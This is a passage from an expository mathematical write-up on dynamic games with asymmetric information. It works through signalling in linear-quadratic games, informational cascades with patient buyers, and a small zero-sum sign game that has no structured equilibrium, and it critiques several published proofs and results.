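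Dave can't recover Carol's two estimates from a single effort. He learns only the combination 0.722v̂₁ + 0.240v̂₂, and with other slopes he would learn a different combination. What the partners know in round 2 therefore depends on their slopes in round 1, so the backward algorithm has to cover every possible covariance matrix.

The abstract of the 2019 paper states that the covariances depend on what players observe during the game, as f does. The later versions correct this. The covariances depend on the slopes, and the slopes don't depend on f, so f is the only part of the public summary that can't be computed before the players act.

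A computer can't go through infinitely many matrices, so for their numerical examples Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos guess the slopes for all rounds, calculate E and the covariances forwards from the first round, use these to calculate new slopes backwards from the last, and repeat until the slopes stop changing. For the project, a similar calculation by hand starts with the one-round slope of 0.571 in round 1 and gives 0.678 after one repetition and 0.672 after two.

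The method works unchanged if actions shift the signals by a known amount, because everybody can subtract the shift. It also covers rewards that depend directly on a player's latest signal, in which case her strategy is linear in both that signal and her estimate. *Linear-quadratic Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (2023) treats a state that changes over time and finds a unique Nash equilibrium when both players are restricted to linear strategies.

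### Partners with unequal signals

The table shows the slopes when Dave's signals are noisier than Carol's. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos calculated the two-round slopes, and the one-round slopes follow from the equations for the last round.

| Noise variance (Carol, Dave) | One-round game | First of two rounds | Last of two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.571, 0.571 | 0.672, 0.672 | 0.533, 0.533 |
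| 1, 2 | 0.547, 0.568 | 0.670, 0.662 | 0.522, 0.537 |
| 0, 2 | 0.553, 0.638 | 0.713, 0.678 | 0.500, 0.625 |

When the variances are 1 and 2, Carol has the higher slope in the first of two rounds because of signalling. Dave relies more on Carol's signal than she does on his, so her effort has more influence on his later behaviour and she has more reason to raise it. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos attribute her higher slope to her better estimate of v, but her estimate is just as good in a one-round game, where her slope is lower than Dave's.

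Dave has the higher slope in round 2, which they interpret as extra effort to compensate for Carol's effort in round 1. The equations for the last round give a different reason. With unequal signals they become

L_C = 1/2 + L_D E_D/4 and L_D = 1/2 + L_C E_C/4,

where E_C measures how strongly Carol's estimate depends on v once the public signals are known. Her fresh signal is more accurate than Dave's, so E_C is 0.286 and E_D only 0.167. Dave's estimate of v is therefore a better guide to Carol's effort than hers is to his, and he responds to it more strongly. Nothing in these equations refers to compensation, and Dave doesn't work harder on average either. If v is 1, Carol's average effort in round 2 is 0.460 and Dave's is 0.436.

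The last row of the table shows even more clearly that slopes can mislead. Carol knows v from the start through her private signal, and Dave infers it from her effort in round 1. In round 2 both know v, but their slopes are 0.5 and 0.625 because they learned it in different ways. Carol's estimate follows v whatever the public record contains, so E_C = 1 and f_C = 0. Dave's estimate comes from the public record, which includes Carol's effort, so E_D = 0 and f_D = v.

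These values give the slopes 1/2 and 1/2 + 1/8. The public terms satisfy

m_C = (L_D f_D + m_D)/4 and m_D = (L_C f_C + m_C)/4,

so m_C is v/6 and m_D is v/24. Carol's effort is v/2 + v/6 = 2v/3, and Dave's is 5v/8 + v/24 = 2v/3. Both do exactly what they would do under full information.

In round 1 of this game, Dave has no reason to signal, since Carol already knows v. His slope is still higher than in the one-round game, but only because Carol raises hers to influence him and he matches some of the extra effort he expects from her.

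In longer games too, the public term makes up a growing share of the partners' response to the attribute, so a falling slope does not mean that they respond less to it. With ten rounds and equal signals, the reported slopes fall towards 0.5 as E approaches zero. In the two-round game, the slope falls from 0.672 to 0.533, while the average effort at a given v rises from 0.336v to 0.489v. With a very long public record, f is close to v, and a slope of 1/2 plus a public term of v/6 again gives 2v/3.

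### What a single planner would achieve

Each partner ignores the benefit that her effort gives the other, but a planner who chose both efforts to maximise the sum of the rewards would take it into account. If v is known, the planner sets both efforts equal to v and earns v², or 1 per round on average. The partners each choose 2v/3 and earn 8v²/9, or 0.889 per round on average.

When the signals are noisy, a planner who sees both also has better information than either partner. To separate the two advantages, the table includes partners who want to maximise the sum of their rewards but can't share their signals. The values are expected joint rewards for a single round, and the noise in the second column has variance 1.

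| | Noisy signals | v known |
|---|---|---|
| Planner who sees both signals | 0.667 | 1 |
| Partners with a common goal and separate signals | 0.333 | 1 |
| Carol and Dave in equilibrium | 0.327 | 0.889 |

Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos distinguish these three situations and attribute the gap between the planner and the game to strategic behaviour. That is right when v is known, but with noisy signals, 0.333 of the total gap of 0.340 comes from the separate signals and less than 0.007 from the partners' separate goals. Partners with a common goal would use a slope of 2/3. The equilibrium slope in the first of two rounds happens to be very close, at 0.672, so signalling removes nearly all of the loss caused by separate goals in that round.

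They don't calculate the middle case for longer games. That case is hard because teammates can also pass information to one another through their actions, and linear strategies are not always optimal for teams.

The paper reports that the planner's average reward per round rises with the length of the game, and it does, from 0.667 for one round to 0.733 for two. The paper's slopes imply that the partners' average also rises, from 0.327 to 0.487. In the last round of a ten-round game, the partners would expect to earn 0.84, because by then they know v quite accurately. The paper instead reports that the partners' average falls as the game gets longer, and attributes this to growing uncertainty about future rewards. The reported fall is probably a calculation mistake.

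### The LQG game with independent types

Vasal and Anastasopoulos (2016), in *Signaling equilibria for dynamic LQG games with asymmetric information*, had earlier studied two players whose private information is independent. Each player observes her own private information, called her type, exactly. Her type in the next round is a linear function of her current type and both players' actions, plus Gaussian noise that is independent of the other player's noise.

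A player learns nothing about the other's type from her own, so her estimate of it is the public mean. In the project's notation, E is zero and f is that mean. As in the public-good game, the players don't need private beliefs about each other. A player's expected future cost (the model uses costs instead of rewards) is quadratic in her own type and the two public means.

The public means change with the observed actions, much as f does in the project. The dependent signals add E, which links a player's own estimate to what she expects the other player to think.

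Signalling occurs in both models. Suppose a player's type has two independent components, each with variance 1. If her action is their sum, the other player learns the sum, and the variance of each component falls to 1/2. If her action depends only on the first component, the other player learns that component exactly and learns nothing about the second. Future beliefs therefore depend on the slopes of the strategies, and Vasal and Anastasopoulos have to solve a matrix equation for every possible pair of covariance matrices.

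### Whether a linear equilibrium exists

The published theorem for dependent signals assumes that the matrix of reward coefficients is negative definite, so the reward is negative unless v and all the actions are zero. The project doesn't satisfy this condition, because each partner earns 4 when v = 3 and both efforts are 2. The 2020 version of the paper requires only that the matrix be symmetric.

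The proof only needs each player's expected total reward to curve downwards as a function of her own action. Otherwise she could keep raising it by choosing ever more extreme actions. Negative definite rewards guarantee this, since future rewards can then never be positive, but other rewards can satisfy the condition too. In round 1 of the project, the coefficient of the squared effort is −0.98 if both slopes are positive and −0.22 if both are negative. If the slopes differ, it is −0.98 for one partner and −0.01 for the other, so all four equilibria satisfy the condition.

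Like the general theorem, this one doesn't show that the equations have a solution, even with this condition. For two rounds with equal signals, the quadratic equation above proves that linear equilibria exist. For ten rounds, the evidence for them is that the computer's iterations converged.

One obstacle to a general proof is that beliefs can jump, as in the network game. If Carol's slope is 0.001, Dave can recover her signal exactly, but if it is 0, he learns nothing. Vasal and Anastasopoulos give conditions that guarantee a solution for independent types, but only when each action is a single number.

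The problem is easier without signalling. *Common Information based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (2014) considers games in which the players' strategies don't affect how beliefs are updated. It proves that if the costs are quadratic and satisfy a further condition, there is exactly one common information based Markov perfect equilibrium, even when the players may use nonlinear strategies.

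## Buyers judging a product: when public learning stops

Carol's effort could be any number, so Dave could work out her signal from it exactly. Someone who only decides whether to buy a product reveals much less, and sometimes nothing. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that a whole crowd can then settle on the wrong choice even though everyone in it reasons correctly.

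### How a cascade starts

In their model, people decide one after another whether to buy a product. The hidden state V is the product's quality, which is good or bad with equal probability. The product costs 0.5 and is worth 1 if good and 0 if bad. Each person has one private signal, sees all earlier choices and chooses once. The signals are independent given V. Suppose each signal is wrong with probability 0.25. A good signal then triples the odds that the product is good, and a bad one divides them by 3.

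The first person follows her signal. If she buys, everyone knows her signal was good, and the second person starts from odds of 3 to 1 that the product is good. He buys too if his own signal is good. If it is bad, his odds fall to 1 to 1, and by assumption he tosses a coin.

The third person sees two purchases. The first multiplies the odds by 3. The second is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin toss. It had probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 if the product is good and 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 if it is bad, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.4. The public odds are now 4.2. If the third person's own signal is bad, her odds are 4.2/3 = 1.4, and she buys. She would also buy with a good signal, so the fourth person learns nothing from her purchase. He therefore faces the same public odds of 4.2 and buys whatever his signal is, as does everyone after him.

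This is an informational cascade. Actions no longer depend on private signals, so public learning stops. Two refusals at the start also cause a cascade, in which every later buyer refuses.

Odds of 4.2 correspond to a probability of 0.808. The public belief stays there permanently, so a crowd in a buying cascade is right with probability 0.808. If the product is good, the first two people start a buying cascade with probability 0.656 and a refusing one with probability 0.156. If they start neither, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. The cascade that eventually forms is therefore a buying one with probability 0.656/(0.656 + 0.156), which is again 0.808. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is about 0.0002.

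The table compares this crowd, however large, with one person alone and with eleven people who pool their signals and follow the majority.

| One signal is wrong | The crowd settles on the wrong choice | Most of eleven pooled signals are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.0003 |
| 0.25 | 0.192 | 0.034 |
| 0.4 | 0.368 | 0.247 |

The evidence behind a cascade does not grow with its length, so the odds are still 4.2 after a thousand purchases in a row. This makes cascades fragile. Suppose a public test indicates that the product is bad, and that the test errs with probability 0.3, which makes it less reliable than any private signal. The odds fall to 1.8, so a person with a bad signal now refuses to buy, and choices become informative again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that one public signal per thousand people, as reliable as a private one, raises the probability of a correct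 cascade from 0.81 to 0.86, and that ten per thousand raise it to 0.98.

They also prove that a cascade eventually starts under much more general conditions, provided that a signal has finitely many possible values and no value rules out any quality. If choices stayed informative for long enough, later people could infer the quality almost perfectly from them, and no single signal would be strong enough to change anyone's mind. The result depends on signals having limited strength. Acemoglu and colleagues found that people can learn the truth in the long run if private signals can be arbitrarily strong, as Vasal and Anastasopoulos (2022) recount in *A Framework for Studying Decentralized Bayesian Learning with Strategic Agents*.

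### Investors who act again and again

Everyone in the 1992 model acts once, so nobody has a reason to wait for more information or try to influence later choices. Vasal and Anastasopoulos extend the theory to players who act in every round and whose payoffs may depend on one another's actions. Each player has her own type and receives new noisy signals about it. Because the types are independent, beliefs about other players are public, as in the public-good game, and a player needs a private belief only about her own type.

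In their main example, each player's type is her talent, 1 or −1, and it never changes. In each round she either invests in the team (a = 1) or doesn't (a = 0), and investing may also give her more accurate signals. Investing earns her λ times her own type plus 1 − λ times the average type of the others. Let ξ be the probability she assigns to her own type being high, and let ξ̂ be the average public estimate of the same probability for the others. Her prescription has to satisfy

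γ*(· | ξ) maximises E[ a(λ(2ξ − 1) + (1 − λ)(2ξ̂ − 1)) + δW(F(π, γ*, a), ξ′) ],

where ξ′ is her next private belief, F updates the public belief π using all players' actions, and W is her expected future reward.

This equation is hard to solve in general, but easy when a player's own type can't affect her decision. If λ + (1 − λ)(2ξ̂ − 1) ≤ 0 for every player, nobody invests, not even a player who is certain that her type is high. If −λ + (1 − λ)(2ξ̂ − 1) ≥ 0, everyone invests. Vasal and Anastasopoulos prove that once the public belief is in either region, it stays there.

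Suppose λ = 0.25 and a run of bad early signals has lowered the public estimate of everyone to 0.3, although all the types are high. Each player gradually learns that her own type is high, but she still expects to earn 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.4 = −0.05 from investing. So all the players stay out, and what they have learned about themselves never becomes public. If they all invested, each would earn 1 in every round.

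The paper's claim that the group always ends up in such a cascade can't be true for every λ. Since 2ξ̂ − 1 lies between −1 and 1, neither condition can hold when λ is above 0.5, so a player's own type always matters to her.

### One fixed signal and two integers

Bistritz, Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos (2019), in *Do Informational Cascades Happen with Non-myopic Agents?*, return to a single product that everyone is judging, and let the buyers wait. Each of the N buyers has one fixed signal, which is wrong with probability p. In each turn, one buyer is picked at random and either buys and leaves the market or waits, perhaps to be picked again. Buying earns 1 if the product is good and −1 if it is bad, and δ is again the discount factor. Other people's purchases affect a buyer only through the information they reveal.

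Only three prescriptions are worth considering: buy whatever the signal, wait whatever the signal, or buy if the signal is good and wait if it is bad. The buyer's action reveals her signal completely under the third prescription and not at all under the other two.

In principle, the public belief covers 2^(N+1) combinations of the product's quality and the buyers' signals, but each signal is either publicly known or as uncertain as it was at the start. Let y be the number of good signals revealed so far minus the number of bad ones, and let q = (1 − p)/p. The public odds that the product is good are then q^y. A buyer who hasn't revealed her signal multiplies these odds by q if her signal is good and divides them by q if it is bad.

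A buyer can compute her private belief from the public belief and her own signal, which never changes. Unlike the user of the network, she therefore doesn't need to update it separately. If she waited with a good signal when she was supposed to buy, the others wrongly counted her signal as bad, so she replaces that bad signal in the total with her good one.

To decide whether to wait, she also needs to know how much is left to learn. Let w be the number of buyers who can reveal nothing more, because they have already done so or have bought. Bistritz and colleagues prove that y and w, along with whether she has revealed her own signal, are enough. With eleven buyers, an equation that tracks each buyer separately needs a table of 11 × 6^11 prescriptions, or about four billion. Using the two integers y and w instead reduces the table to 2 × 23 × 12 = 552 prescriptions.

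For a buyer who hasn't revealed her signal x, which is 1 if good and −1 if bad, the equilibrium condition is

buy if (q^(y+x) − 1)/(q^(y+x) + 1) > δ E[U(y′, w′)], and wait if it is smaller.

The left side is her expected reward from buying now, which is the probability that the product is good minus the probability that it is bad. U is her expected reward from the next turn on if she waits, averaged over who is picked and what that person does. The new values y′ and w′ depend on how the others interpret her waiting, so the prescription again appears on both sides.

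### Patience does not guarantee learning

This equation has a solution for every δ. In one equilibrium, buyers who haven't revealed their signals follow them while y is −1, 0 or 1. They all buy once y reaches 2 and all wait once it reaches −2. A buyer who cared only about the present could behave the same way.

Far-sighted buyers keep to it because waiting pays only if others go on revealing their signals. At y = 2 everyone expects the rest to buy regardless, so there is nothing to wait for. With an error rate of 0.25, even a buyer with a bad signal expects to earn 0.5 and buys immediately. In a large crowd, learning stops on the wrong side with probability 0.1. (The figure was 0.192 in the 1992 model because its coin tosses hide some of the signals.)

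Other equilibria may reveal more, but Bistritz and colleagues prove that for any fixed δ below 1, the probability of a cascade approaches 1 as the number of buyers grows. Waiting can never be worth more than δ, since the largest reward is 1 and comes at least one turn later. Once y is so high that even a buyer with a bad signal expects more than δ from buying, everybody buys. With p = 0.25 and δ = 0.99, this happens by the time y reaches 6. Everybody waits by the time y falls to −2, because even a buyer with a good signal would then expect a loss from buying.

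Between these limits, each newly revealed signal moves y up or down by one until y reaches a limit and a cascade begins. The number of signals this takes is small and doesn't depend on the number of buyers, N, so the share of all signals that ever becomes public goes to zero as N grows. Even with a million buyers, a bad product in this example ends in a buying cascade with a probability of at least 0.0009.

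### When waiting pays

The result changes if the number of buyers is fixed and they become more patient. Suppose there are five buyers, again with an error rate of 0.25. Two have bought, revealing good signals, and the third buyer picked has a bad one. Her odds that the product is good are 3 to 1, and buying now would earn her 0.5 on average. If she waits and the remaining two buyers follow their signals, she will face one of these situations.

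| The other two signals | Probability | Her odds | Expected reward from buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 0.4375 | 27 | 0.929 |
| One good, one bad | 0.375 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Both bad | 0.1875 | 1/3 | −0.5 |

Waiting is worth 0.594 on average, compared with 0.5 for buying now, because she can refuse to buy in the last case. If she bought in all three cases, waiting would also be worth 0.5. She prefers to wait if the delay reduces her reward by less than about 16%. With four buyers, she would see only one more signal. Her odds could fall no lower than 1, so nothing she learned could make buying a losing choice, and she would have no reason to wait.

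A buyer with a good signal never has such a reason to wait. The others stop revealing their signals at y = −2. If she had waited, that total would include a bad signal wrongly attributed to her. After she corrects this error, the balance is 0 and her expected reward from buying is zero, not negative. Waiting therefore can't help her avoid a purchase she wouldn't want, so she buys at once and reveals her signal.

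Together, these incentives support an equilibrium in which buyers follow their signals for much longer. For sufficiently high δ, a buying cascade starts only when y is at least 2 and y + w is at least N. Since y is the number of good signals revealed minus the number of bad ones, and w is the total number revealed, y + w is twice the number of good ones. At least half of all N buyers must therefore reveal good signals before a buying cascade can start. If the product is bad, this requires at least half of all signals to be wrong. The published version, *Informational Cascades With Nonmyopic Agents* (Bistritz, Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, 2022), adds that the probability of a buying cascade on a bad product therefore falls exponentially with N. When δ equals 1, there is an equilibrium in which such cascades never happen.

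A good product that has had bad luck does no better when buyers are patient. The probabilities below follow from the two sets of strategies, assuming eleven buyers and an error rate of 0.25.

| | Product bad, learning stops with everyone buying | Product good, learning stops with everyone waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted strategies | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Patient strategies | 0.016 | 0.106 |

The second column even gets slightly worse, because an early run of good signals no longer fixes the outcome, and later bad ones can still bring y down to −2. To restart learning there, a buyer with a good signal would have to buy at an expected loss of 0.5 so that others could learn from her purchase. Patient buyers reveal bad signals because they gain by waiting, but a buyer with a good signal at y = −2 has no similar gain to offset her loss.

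The required patience also grows quickly with the number of buyers. Suppose there are 101 buyers and the first fifty to be picked all had good signals. In the patient equilibrium, a buyer with a bad signal must still wait, even though she puts the odds that the product is good at 3^49 to 1. Buying would earn her an expected reward only about 10⁻²³ below the maximum of 1, so δ must be at least that close to 1. With eleven buyers, by the same calculation, δ must be at least 0.976. Bistritz and colleagues acknowledge that the δ they need may approach 1 as the crowd grows, which is why this result is consistent with the one for large crowds.

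### Finding an equilibrium and using the information

A computer can easily solve for 552 prescriptions, and the two integers preserve everything relevant that the buyers' actions have revealed, but those actions may reveal little. In the short-sighted equilibrium, a large crowd's public belief accurately summarizes only a handful of signals, and the rest stay private. Recording the full history would not help, because when buyers would purchase regardless of their signals, their purchases reveal nothing about those signals.

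The equilibrium equation does not account for what later buyers could learn from a buyer's choice. It can have several solutions at the same δ, and these can differ greatly in how many signals become public. The algorithm determines which solution a program finds. At δ = 1, the numerical procedure that Bistritz and colleagues used converged to the equilibrium with the half-of-all-buyers rule rather than the one without buying cascades.

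Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a group may do better if the first n choices stay hidden until all n people have chosen. If each person's private information is wrong with probability 0.25 and eleven choices are hidden, the first eleven people are wrong that often, but everyone after them is wrong with probability at most 0.034. In a large group this is far better than the 0.192 probability of error that later people face when every choice is visible. Someone has to keep the early choices secret, though, because most of the first eleven would be better off seeing what the others had chosen.

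## A two-stage game that has no structured equilibrium

Every game so far has had at least one structured equilibrium. *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis, 2024) describes a game that has none and is small enough to solve by hand. Like every finite game, it has a PBE, but in that PBE one player must act differently after two histories that leave him with the same beliefs.

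### Keeping or flipping a sign

Chance draws a sign, plus or minus, with equal probability. Alice sees it and either keeps it or flips it. Bob (not the Bob of the public-good game) sees whether she flipped it, but not the original sign or the current one. He then plays U or D, and the game ends.

Bob pays whatever Alice earns, so the game is zero-sum. She earns c for keeping the sign, where c is between 0 and 1/3, and nothing for flipping it. Bob's move then gives her one of these rewards:

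| | Bob plays U | Bob plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Current sign is plus | 2 | 0 |
| Current sign is minus | 0 | 1 |

Bob is in effect guessing the current sign. U is the right guess if the sign is minus, and D if it is plus. A wrong guess lowers his payoff by 2 if the sign is plus and by 1 if it is minus. The calculations below use c = 0.1.

Only Alice has private information, and the only part of it that still matters in round 2 is the current sign, so the public belief is a single number b, the probability that the current sign is plus. A structured strategy gives Bob one probability of playing U for each value of b. His expected loss is 2b if he plays U and 1 − b if he plays D, so he prefers U when b is below 1/3, prefers D when b is above 1/3, and is indifferent when b equals 1/3.

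### The only Nash equilibrium

Let p be the probability that Alice flips a minus and q the probability that she keeps a plus. Both of these choices leave the sign at plus. In a zero-sum game, Alice's equilibrium strategies are the ones that maximise what she can guarantee herself against Bob's best reply. Here that guaranteed payoff is

0.05(1 − p + q) + min(p, (1 − q)/2) + min(q, (1 − p)/2).

The first term is Alice's average reward for keeping the sign. The second is what Bob pays on average after a flip. If he plays U, he pays 2 whenever Alice has flipped a minus, which happens with probability p/2, so his average payment is p. If he plays D, he pays 1 whenever she has flipped a plus, so his average payment is (1 − q)/2. He picks the action with the smaller average payment. The third term is the corresponding minimum for a sign that Alice kept.

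This expression is linear in p and q except where one of the minima switches from one amount to the other, so Tang and colleagues only have to compare the corners.

| p (flips a minus) | q (keeps a plus) | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.525 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.575 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.717 |

The last corner is better than all the others, so Alice has only one equilibrium strategy. She makes the final sign plus with probability 1/3, whatever the original sign was. By Bayes' rule, Bob's belief that the final sign is plus is p/(p + 1 − q) = 1/3 after a flip and q/(q + 1 − p) = 1/3 after no flip, so he is indifferent in both cases.

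Alice must also be willing to randomise. Write uF for the probability that Bob plays U after a flip and uK for the probability that he plays it after she keeps the sign. If she sees a minus, flipping earns her 2uF and keeping it earns 0.1 + 1 − uK. If she sees a plus, keeping it earns her 0.1 + 2uK and flipping it earns 1 − uF. She is indifferent in both cases if

2uF + uK = 1.1 and uF + 2uK = 0.9.

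The solution is uF = 0.433 and uK = 0.233 (in general, 1/3 + c and 1/3 − c). Alice then earns 0.867 if the original sign is minus and 0.567 if it is plus, which averages to the 0.717 in the table.

So Bob's belief is 1/3 after either action, yet he has to play U with probability 0.433 after one and 0.233 after the other. A structured strategy allows him only one probability at that belief. Since every PBE is a Nash equilibrium and this game has just one Nash equilibrium, it has no structured PBE. If c were 0, both probabilities would be 1/3 and the equilibrium would be structured, but any positive c makes them differ.

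### Why one probability is not enough

If uF and uK must equal the same value u, the first condition becomes 3u = 1.1 and the second becomes 3u = 0.9. Alice is then indifferent about a minus only at u ≈ 0.367 and about a plus only at u = 0.3. The table shows what she does at other values of u.

| Bob's u | Alice sees a minus | Alice sees a plus | Current sign | Bob's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
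| Below 0.3 | Keeps it | Flips it | Always minus | U |
| 0.3 to 0.367 | Keeps it | Keeps it | Plus half the time | D |
| Above 0.367 | Flips it | Keeps it | Always plus | D |

In the first row Bob would want to raise u to 1, and in the other two lower it to 0. At exactly u = 0.3 or u = 0.367, Alice randomises for only one original sign. If she ever flips, Bob can then infer the current sign from the flip, and he has a definite best reply.

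The two probabilities differ because Alice is rewarded for keeping the sign, which makes keeping more attractive to her whatever she sees. To offset this, Bob has to raise 2uF + uK and lower uF + 2uK, which he can do only by raising uF and lowering uK. If he used the same probability for both, his best choice would be 0.3, and Alice could then earn 0.75 on average instead of 0.717.

### Choosing among equally good replies

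By the time Bob moves, Alice has already earned or forgone her 0.1. Whether she flipped doesn't affect anything he can still influence, since the sign is plus with probability 1/3 either way. So he does have a best reply that ignores her action, and in fact every reply is a best reply.

The same was true of the network game, where a player always had a best reply that depended only on her private belief and the public belief. But in equilibrium Bob must also choose, from the replies that are equally good for him, one that keeps Alice indifferent, and the 0.1 does affect her choice. Similarly, the network user who saw "not secure" had to send a request with probability exactly 2/27 to keep the attacker indifferent. She faced only one history, but Bob faces two with the same belief and needs a different probability for each.

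Tang, Tavafoghi and colleagues (2021) gave this explanation in *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* for an earlier, three-round version of the game. The summary in their model contains the most recent actions as well as beliefs, so in the two-round game Bob could still tell from it whether Alice had flipped the sign. They therefore put an idle round between her move and his, so that the summary no longer includes her action when he acts. A summary that covers the last d rounds of actions fails in the same way if there are d idle rounds, so remembering a little more history does not solve the problem in general.

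According to Tang and colleagues, the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole had already met this difficulty in games where everyone sees all actions and each player has a fixed private type. In what they called a Markov sequential equilibrium, players rely on a compressed history and on beliefs about one another's types. They found an example that has no such equilibrium, and there, too, players can sustain an equilibrium only by using information that doesn't affect payoffs.

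Maskin and Tirole proposed limits of approximate equilibria as an alternative. The sign game shows why this can work. Suppose Alice flips a minus with probability 0.343 instead of 1/3 and otherwise plays as before. Bob's belief is then 0.340 after a flip and 0.337 after she keeps the sign. Because these beliefs differ, a structured strategy can now assign them the probabilities 0.433 and 0.233. Alice remains indifferent, and Bob loses less than 0.006 more than he would if he always played D. This extra loss disappears as Alice's probability of flipping a minus approaches 1/3. The limit is the exact equilibrium, which is not structured, even though the approximate equilibria are.

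### Are such equilibria plausible?

Tavafoghi and colleagues give reasons for setting aside equilibria that rely on irrelevant details, and illustrate these reasons with a game that two players play twice. In one equilibrium, player 2 accepts a reward of 3 in the first round, although she could have had 10, because the players will then coordinate on a second-round outcome worth 10 to her, for a total of 13. If she takes the 10 in the first round, they coordinate on an outcome worth only 2, for a total of 12. The two rounds are otherwise unconnected, so her first action affects the second round only because the players have agreed that it should.

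Tavafoghi and colleagues doubt that players would reach such agreements in a complicated, changing environment where each knows different things. They also point out that the arrangement breaks down if players misread each other's actions too often. In their view, strategies should not depend on parts of the past that no longer matter, and small changes in the past should have small effects.

These arguments are reasonable when there is a structured equilibrium to use instead. Their example has four, but the sign game has none. The sign game's equilibrium also persists when Alice's action is observed with error. Suppose both players see only a public report of her action, and the report is wrong with probability 0.1. Alice's strategy doesn't change, and Bob's belief is still 1/3 after either report. He now has to play U with probability 0.458 after a reported flip and 0.208 otherwise, a wider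 gap than without noise.

### The conjecture and the theorem for zero-sum games

Ouyang and colleagues had conjectured that every game in their model has a structured equilibrium, although the usual proof fails because payoffs can jump. To make the conjecture precise, they stated that it is enough to find one PBE in which the players act the same way after any two public histories that lead to the same public beliefs.

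The sign game has only one candidate, and it violates the condition. The method's second public belief, calculated as if Alice had acted without looking at the sign, doesn't help Bob either, because it puts probability 1/2 on plus after either action. Tang, Tavafoghi and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the conjecture is false.

The game also conflicts with a theorem in which Tavafoghi and colleagues (2018) stated that every zero-sum game in their model has an equilibrium in summarised strategies. They reasoned that because all equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same payoff, the value of the next round should change continuously with the public belief, and the usual fixed-point argument should then work.

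The argument's weak point seems to be the inference from a unique equilibrium payoff to continuous values. Only Alice's average payoff is the same in every equilibrium, but the equation for round 1 uses her payoff for each current sign separately. When b is just below 1/3, Bob plays U, and she gets 2 if the sign is plus and 0 if it is minus. When b is just above 1/3, he plays D, and she gets 0 if the sign is plus and 1 if it is minus. Her average payoff changes from 2b to 1 − b, and both equal 2/3 at b = 1/3, so the average is continuous there even though her payoff for each sign jumps.

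Tavafoghi and colleagues conjectured that, in games that are not zero-sum, one can always choose an equilibrium of each round for each belief so that the values vary continuously. But in the sign game, Bob's best reply is unique on either side of 1/3, so no choice at 1/3 can remove the jump.

### Vasal's existence proof

In 2020, Vasal announced a proof of a more general result, that structured equilibria exist in all finite-horizon games with independent private information. The sign game belongs to this class because the current sign is Alice's type, her action determines how the sign changes, and Bob has no private information.

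The proof begins with games in which players must play every action with at least a small probability ε. Bayes' rule then always applies, and payoffs change continuously with the strategies. Vasal considers the set of all structured strategy profiles, meaning those in which players behave the same way after any two histories with the same public belief. Glicksberg's fixed-point theorem is supposed to provide an equilibrium in this set for every ε. The proof ends by taking the limit of these equilibria as ε goes to zero.

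Glicksberg's theorem requires the set to be compact and convex. Compactness here means that the set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its profiles. Convexity means that the set contains the average of any two of its profiles. In the sign game, the set is neither compact nor convex.

In the approximate equilibrium above, Alice flips a minus with probability 0.343 and Bob's two beliefs differ slightly, so the profile is structured. It remains structured as Alice's probability approaches 1/3, but the limit isn't structured, because Bob's beliefs become equal there while his probabilities remain 0.433 and 0.233. The set of structured profiles is therefore not compact. Changing 0.343 to 0.323 also gives a structured profile, because Bob's beliefs still differ. The average of these two profiles is the exact equilibrium, which isn't structured, so the set isn't convex either.

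The error in Vasal's proof concerns whether the set of structured profiles is closed, meaning that it contains its limits. Vasal correctly shows that the profiles for which two beliefs are equal form a closed set. But the structured profiles also include all those for which the beliefs differ, and those do not form a closed set. The proof doesn't discuss convexity. Treating the set as if each player chose a strategy from it independently is also a problem, because whether Bob may use two different probabilities depends on what Alice does.

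Letting ε go to zero can't repair the proof. For any ε below 0.233, the sign game with the minimum probabilities has the same unique equilibrium as before, because that equilibrium already gives every action a probability of at least 0.233. That equilibrium isn't structured, so there are no structured equilibria to take a limit of.

No correction to Vasal's paper seems to have appeared, and Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos still treated the general question as open in 2025.

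### A hidden state that never changes

The sign game doesn't fit the model with dependent signals, in which V is fixed and the reward in each round depends only on V and on that round's actions. If V is the original sign, Bob's payoff also depends on what Alice did in the previous round.

The argument about beliefs would also fail. The original sign was plus with probability 2/3 after a flip and 1/3 after Alice keeps the sign. A structured strategy based on Bob's belief about V could therefore assign 0.433 to the first belief and 0.233 to the second.

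If we change the round 2 payoffs to depend only on the original sign, the game has a structured equilibrium. Alice gains nothing by flipping, so she always keeps the sign and collects 0.1. Bob learns nothing, so his belief stays at 1/2 and he plays D.

A slightly larger game does fit the model and still has no structured equilibrium. V is plus with probability 0.2 and minus with probability 0.8. Alice sees V and presses one of three buttons, which Bob observes. Bob then plays U or D for the same rewards as in the sign game, with V in place of the current sign. The buttons give Alice these rewards, which Bob again pays:

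| Button | V is plus | V is minus |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 0 |
| Green | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Blue | −1 | 0.3 |

In equilibrium, Alice presses red if V is plus, and presses red or blue with equal probability if V is minus. After blue, Bob therefore knows that V is minus and plays U. After red, he believes that V is plus with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3, so he is indifferent between U and D. When V is minus, Alice's expected payoff is 0.3 if she presses blue and equals the probability that Bob plays D if she presses red. She is willing to randomise only if Bob plays U with probability 0.7 after red.

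Alice never presses green, but Bob's reply to green must give her no incentive to press it. Let g be the probability that Bob would play U if she pressed green.

- If V is minus, green would earn her 0.1 + 1 − g, compared with 0.3 in equilibrium, so g must be at least 0.8.
- If V is plus, green would earn her −0.4 + 2g, compared with 1.4 in equilibrium, so g can be at most 0.9.

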